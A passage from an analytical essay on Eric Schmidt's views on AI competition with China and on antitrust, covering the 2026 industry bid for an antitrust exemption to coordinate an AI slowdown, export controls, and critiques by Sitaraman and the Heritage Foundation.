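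A comparison of four industries cannot prove that antitrust made the difference. Computer chips became vastly cheaper and more powerful over these decades, which would have produced rapid growth under almost any competition policy, and aircraft had no comparable improvement. Wu claims only that enforcement was one of many factors. To the objection that foreign competition explains the contrast, he replies that computing faced European and Japanese rivals too, and he suggests that weak competition at home had made American carmakers more vulnerable to Japan. The comparison is stronger evidence against the claim that antitrust cases hand an industry to foreigners, because the American computer industry kept its lead despite decades of lawsuits.

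Wu's points about lobbying also apply to SCSP's blended funds. Companies lobby for subsidies, and declining ones may lobby hardest, so public money can go to the wrong firms. Antitrust differs because few companies want the government to sue them, and the government must prove its case in court. But Wu acknowledges that companies may lobby officials to sue a rival, and that powerful firms may seek immunity.

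### The 2026 request for an exemption

Leading AI companies sought such an immunity in 2026. Antitrust law also covers agreements between competitors, and companies may break it by jointly delaying a product, even over safety concerns. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether rival laboratories could coordinate a slowdown in advanced AI. At one point that year, senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

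Competitors that want to collaborate face real legal uncertainty. Just Security noted that the government's general guidelines on such collaboration no longer apply, and that official advice on a particular plan often takes months. A lawsuit that September accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of already agreeing to slow development at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

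FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust, Law360 reported in *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies had asked regulators and Congress for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

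For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted a panel of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could lawfully weigh safety against a loss of competition, citing a Supreme Court case in which engineers had defended a ban on competitive bidding as a protection for the public.

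SCSP does not appear to have taken a public position on the request, and its other views do not suggest it would support it. The companies wanted antitrust relief so they could slow AI development together, while SCSP had asked Trump for programmes to speed it up. Someone mainly concerned with staying ahead of China would have good reason to side with the FTC.

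## What Schmidt himself has argued

Schmidt has opposed breaking up large technology companies, a position that neither the commission nor SCSP took in its main proposals. His view of the competition with China has changed. In 2021 he thought that American companies could not match China's resources without a much more active government. By 2026 he was saying that money for data centres was the real limit on AI, and that American capital markets were unusually good at supplying it.

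### The 2021 Senate testimony

Schmidt appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 23 February 2021, a week before the commission released its final report. According to the South China Morning Post, he told the senators that the United States was "one or two years ahead of China, not five or 10", and that China was well ahead in face recognition.

Schmidt mostly wanted public money and central direction. In his written statement, *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, Schmidt (2021) asked for a White House council, chaired by the vice president, to set technology priorities. He wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, and proposed a 40% tax credit for building plants and another $12 billion for research over five years. Companies from allied countries could also claim the credit.

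He attached conditions to some of the help. The Pentagon would share its radio spectrum with companies that built a 5G network quickly and at their own cost, and the winners of future spectrum auctions would have to meet strict construction requirements. He also suggested spending the $81 billion from a recent auction on network infrastructure.

Schmidt discussed the size of firms mainly in relation to platforms. In industries with strong network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it, he expected the winner to take everything. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that America needs global platforms or will have to use Chinese ones, "which is a disaster" (official hearing record, *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security*, 2022). In *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (2022), he returned to the risks that foreign platforms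 pose to American society.

A global platform has to be large, but that doesn't mean one company must dominate the market at home. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified beside Schmidt and described another way to reach that size. China has 1.4 billion people whose data can train AI. The United States and its closest allies have 1.1 billion, or nearly 2.9 billion with Mexico, India and Brazil. Smith wanted trade and privacy agreements to connect these markets, which would help any company that could sell in them.

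### Racing and its risks

In *Innovation Power*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Schmidt argued that a country's strength increasingly depends on how well it invents, adopts and adapts new technology. In April 2023, after Elon Musk and others called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI, Schmidt refused to support it because "it will simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported. He instead wanted companies and others to meet quickly and agree on safeguards.

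By November 2024 he was putting more weight on finishing first. He told a Harvard audience that artificial general intelligence could act as a workforce of "AI scientists" and speed up research, so a lead of a few months "can get amplified", according to The Harvard Crimson (2024). This is his best argument for scale in computing power, since a country with more chips can run more of these scientists. It has little bearing on how many companies should own the chips. If a few months could decide the outcome, depending on one or two laboratories would be risky, because one bad technical choice could erase the lead.

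In March 2025 he took a more cautious line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper he wrote with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They warned against a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. A rival that saw one country about to gain permanent dominance would try to stop it, perhaps with cyberattacks or even strikes on its data centres, and they thought this threat already deterred both sides. They also asked governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI away from terrorists and to make more chips at home.

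SCSP had recently offered the Manhattan Project as one model for an American programme, so Schmidt was arguing against part of his own organisation's proposal. He repeated the warning that June at an AI exposition in Washington, where he described an imaginary competitor about six months behind the United States (Fortune, 2025).

At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, Schmidt called for international coordination on enforceable safety measures, according to the organisers' release, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Joins a Fireside Chat at 2025 WAIC* (Kyodo News PR Wire, 2025). In August he and Selina Xu, who researches China and technology policy in his office, wrote in The New York Times that Silicon Valley was too fixated on superhuman AI. They argued that nobody knew when it would arrive and that China was meanwhile using existing AI across its economy.

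This is hard to reconcile with what he had said at Harvard nine months earlier. If the first country to build artificial general intelligence gains a profound advantage, concentrating on it makes sense even when its arrival date is uncertain. The essay is closer to SCSP's concern with diffusion, and it gives less reason to favour the few companies that can afford the most advanced models.

### Money, power and the six-month gap

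Schmidt testified to a House committee about energy for AI in April 2025. In a 2026 discussion with the economist Alan Blinder, he recalled telling Congress that the American technology industry would need another 90 to 100 gigawatts of power by 2030, according to ZN.ua's Ukrainian report *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*. He told Blinder that a one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, costs about $50 billion. At that price, the whole expansion would cost $4.5 trillion to $5 trillion.

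The $32 billion that the commission wanted Congress to spend on AI research in 2026 would pay for less than two-thirds of one such data centre. In 2021 Schmidt was most concerned with the scale of public budgets, but spending of this kind has to come mostly from private investors. He now wants companies to build data centres with their own power supplies, away from cities, and in March 2026 Fortune published his commentary *Big Tech should power its own AI ambitions*. He has a data centre business, so he knows the costs and stands to profit from the construction.

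Schmidt's view of China's position changed quickly. Chang reported in *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins* that, around the end of 2025, Schmidt told a Harvard forum that China might fall behind because its companies had trouble raising money. In May 2026 he spoke at the exposition of SCSP, which called him its chair in a post promoting the recording. According to a machine-generated transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt: The Future of Technology and AI*, he said that a year earlier he had estimated that China was one to two years behind, but that recent analysis put the gap within six months. He still considered money the main constraint on AI, but now thought China could probably find it.

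He also revised his opinion of export controls. Schmidt had worked with the Trump and Biden administrations to limit China's access to advanced chips, and he still thought the policy had worked for a time. But he said Chinese engineers had used clever software to build models close to the best American ones on Huawei's slower Ascend chips. IT之家 reports the same remarks. He welcomed a real competitor but disliked China's effort to spread open-source models worldwide, because nobody can control how people use them once they are public.

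In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, David Feith gives reasons to doubt that the controls are failing. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he expects the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. Kyle Chan told the House committee on China that Chinese laboratories have turned to efficiency partly because the controls deny them computing power on the American scale. So the controls may be hurting Chinese companies even though they haven't stopped them from building strong models.

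China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, partly because of export controls.

A laboratory with much less computing power than its rival can be only slightly behind, because the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling. If better methods cut it to a tenth every year, for example, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's model a year later, and one with about a third could do so in six months. The follower may catch up sooner if it learns from the leader's published work or trains on the leader's outputs. More computing power therefore helps a country reach a result first, as Schmidt has argued, but it doesn't keep others from reaching it soon afterwards. How much that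 matters depends on whether a short lead grows over time. Schmidt asserted in 2024 that it does, but nobody has yet shown this.

Schmidt also worried in 2026 that other countries would adopt Chinese models. In January he warned that Europe would end up using them unless it invested heavily, according to a headline on the aggregator WorldBrief. At a business summit in San Francisco on 22 October he predicted that most countries would use them, citing their low cost and how quickly China puts AI to work. He also said that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy. The October remarks come from China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short item in a state newspaper with an obvious interest in them. They are still plausible, because he called for dialogue with China in 2022, telling Axios that "we're safer when we talk to each other".

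If Schmidt is right about adoption, much of the world will see the outcome he called a disaster in 2021. He attributes this to price and speed. American companies could respond by charging less and deploying faster, but a protected company would have less reason to do either.

### His statements on antitrust

Schmidt rejected a breakup most clearly in May 2019, when he was about to leave the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Senator Elizabeth Warren had proposed splitting up several large technology companies. "I don't see a basis in law for a breakup", he told The Daily Telegraph (reported in Carbone, 2019, *Google's Eric Schmidt*). He predicted higher prices and warned against interfering with the structure of an industry whose services are free to consumers.

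In that interview, Schmidt was concerned that regulatory bias in the United States and Europe could make Western companies less competitive and favour Chinese ones, but his main argument was about consumers. That argument overstated the law, because courts can break up an unlawful monopoly, although the judges in both Google cases later declined to.

By 2022 Schmidt's argument had come to centre on China. He told Axios that antitrust was "a domestic issue" and that "the real issue is we need to compete against China and win." He wanted the government to talk to the industry about what it would take to produce "globally strong platforms".

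In the same interview he admitted that the industry has excesses and said he was not against restraining them. He thought laws should deal with specific harms, not aim to break companies up. He had been on the other side of such a dispute when he ran the software company Novell and fought Microsoft. He does not appear to have said publicly what he thinks of the remedies in the two Google cases, although the cases concern products that Google built or bought while he was in charge.

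### Whether enforcement would weaken American AI

Schmidt's 2022 argument is missing a step. He started from the need to beat China, said that this takes strong platforms, and treated antitrust as less important. This is a reason against enforcement only if enforcement would weaken the platforms or the AI they pay for, and calling antitrust a domestic issue doesn't show that it would. A lawsuit over search is more than a domestic issue if it affects the contest with China, and if it affects only Americans, the government can go ahead without hurting the country's position in that contest.

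Schmidt may have meant only that Congress has limited time and should spend it on China, which is reasonable advice to a legislator. But the lawyers who bring antitrust cases do not write research budgets or approve power plants, so dropping a case would do little for either.

His later figures better support the missing step. A company with large profits from search can build a $50 billion data centre before anyone knows whether it will pay for itself. A court order that reduced those profits would leave the company less to invest, and lenders might charge it more if it could soon be broken up. Antitrust cases last for years, so with a lead of only six months, even a modest disruption could let China move ahead. A badly designed breakup might also separate an AI laboratory from the engineers, data and customers it depends on. ITIF's argument that only large firms can afford the biggest research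 projects adds to the case.

How much of this applies depends on the remedy. A ban on Google's payments to Apple would have saved Google about $20 billion a year, by the 2022 estimate, before counting any searches it lost. Selling an advertising exchange would have brought in cash but ended a source of profit. Neither remedy would have closed a data centre. Schmidt also credits American capital markets with making the construction possible, and those markets lend to companies that have no monopoly, including Anthropic, in which he was an early investor. The premise is therefore most convincing for a remedy that splits up an AI laboratory or takes away most of the income that supports it, and neither Google case has produced anything close to that.

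### The replies from Sitaraman and Heritage

The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2020) had already answered an earlier version of Schmidt's argument in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech*. He named Schmidt among those who cited China as a reason not to break up the companies, and argued that national security was instead a reason to do so. Many large American companies were working in China or trying to get in, he wrote, so they were not fighting it on America's behalf. Google had opened an AI centre in Beijing and planned a censored search engine. Microsoft had made a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple had moved its Chinese customers' cloud data to China.

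He thought this gave Beijing leverage over the companies and, through their lobbyists, over Washington. In a market with many smaller companies, he argued, some would stay out of China and their lobbyists would seek different policies. He acknowledged that the opposite could happen, since a rich monopolist can afford to give up Chinese customers and a small company with thin margins may not be able to. He replied that the dominant companies of the day were not giving them up. This part of his case is weaker, because limits on investment or technology sharing would address the companies' entanglement with China more directly than a breakup.

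Sitaraman's argument about research is stronger: monopolists may avoid inventions that threaten their own business. AT&T's engineers developed recording technology in the 1930s that could have led to answering machines, but its managers suppressed it because they feared people would make fewer calls. Sitaraman answered the objection that AI is too expensive for smaller companies by saying that Facebook would still have billions of users without Instagram and WhatsApp. He also wanted a breakup to come with a large increase in public research and a public store of data that qualifying businesses could use to train AI.

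Schmidt had asked for much the same public support in 2021, including NAIRR. Government funding for research and computing power reduces the country's need to rely on a monopolist's profits, so his own programme weakens the case against a breakup. Congress then provided only a small part of the money, which restores some of the argument for large companies. But Sitaraman never proposed breaking them up without the public funding.

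Criticism also came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which wanted Congress to ignore the security objections to two Senate bills. The bills would have stopped large platforms from favouring their own products and would have opened Apple's and Google's phones to other app stores. Ellis and Frederick (2022), in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, doubted that these companies could serve as national champions, because the government does not direct them and they can refuse its work. In 2018 Google refused to continue Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, while Schmidt was advising both Google and the Pentagon.

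Ellis and Frederick expected the innovation that matters for defence to come from newer companies such as Anduril, Shield AI and SpaceX. Alphabet spent more than $31 billion on research in 2021, but they thought much of that research would serve Google's commercial interests. Their examples fit drones and spacecraft better than they fit the most advanced AI models, which were already very expensive to build. Heritage also accused the platforms of threatening free speech, so security was not its only reason for supporting the bills.

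Critics said the bills would expose American data, but one bill excluded companies controlled by the Chinese government from its protections and did not require anyone to share data with an organisation that Washington considered a security risk. Both bills would have kept Apple, Google and Amazon intact and changed only how they treat competitors. That is close to the kind of law Schmidt told Axios he preferred, one that deals with specific harms, though Axios did not report whether he supported either bill.
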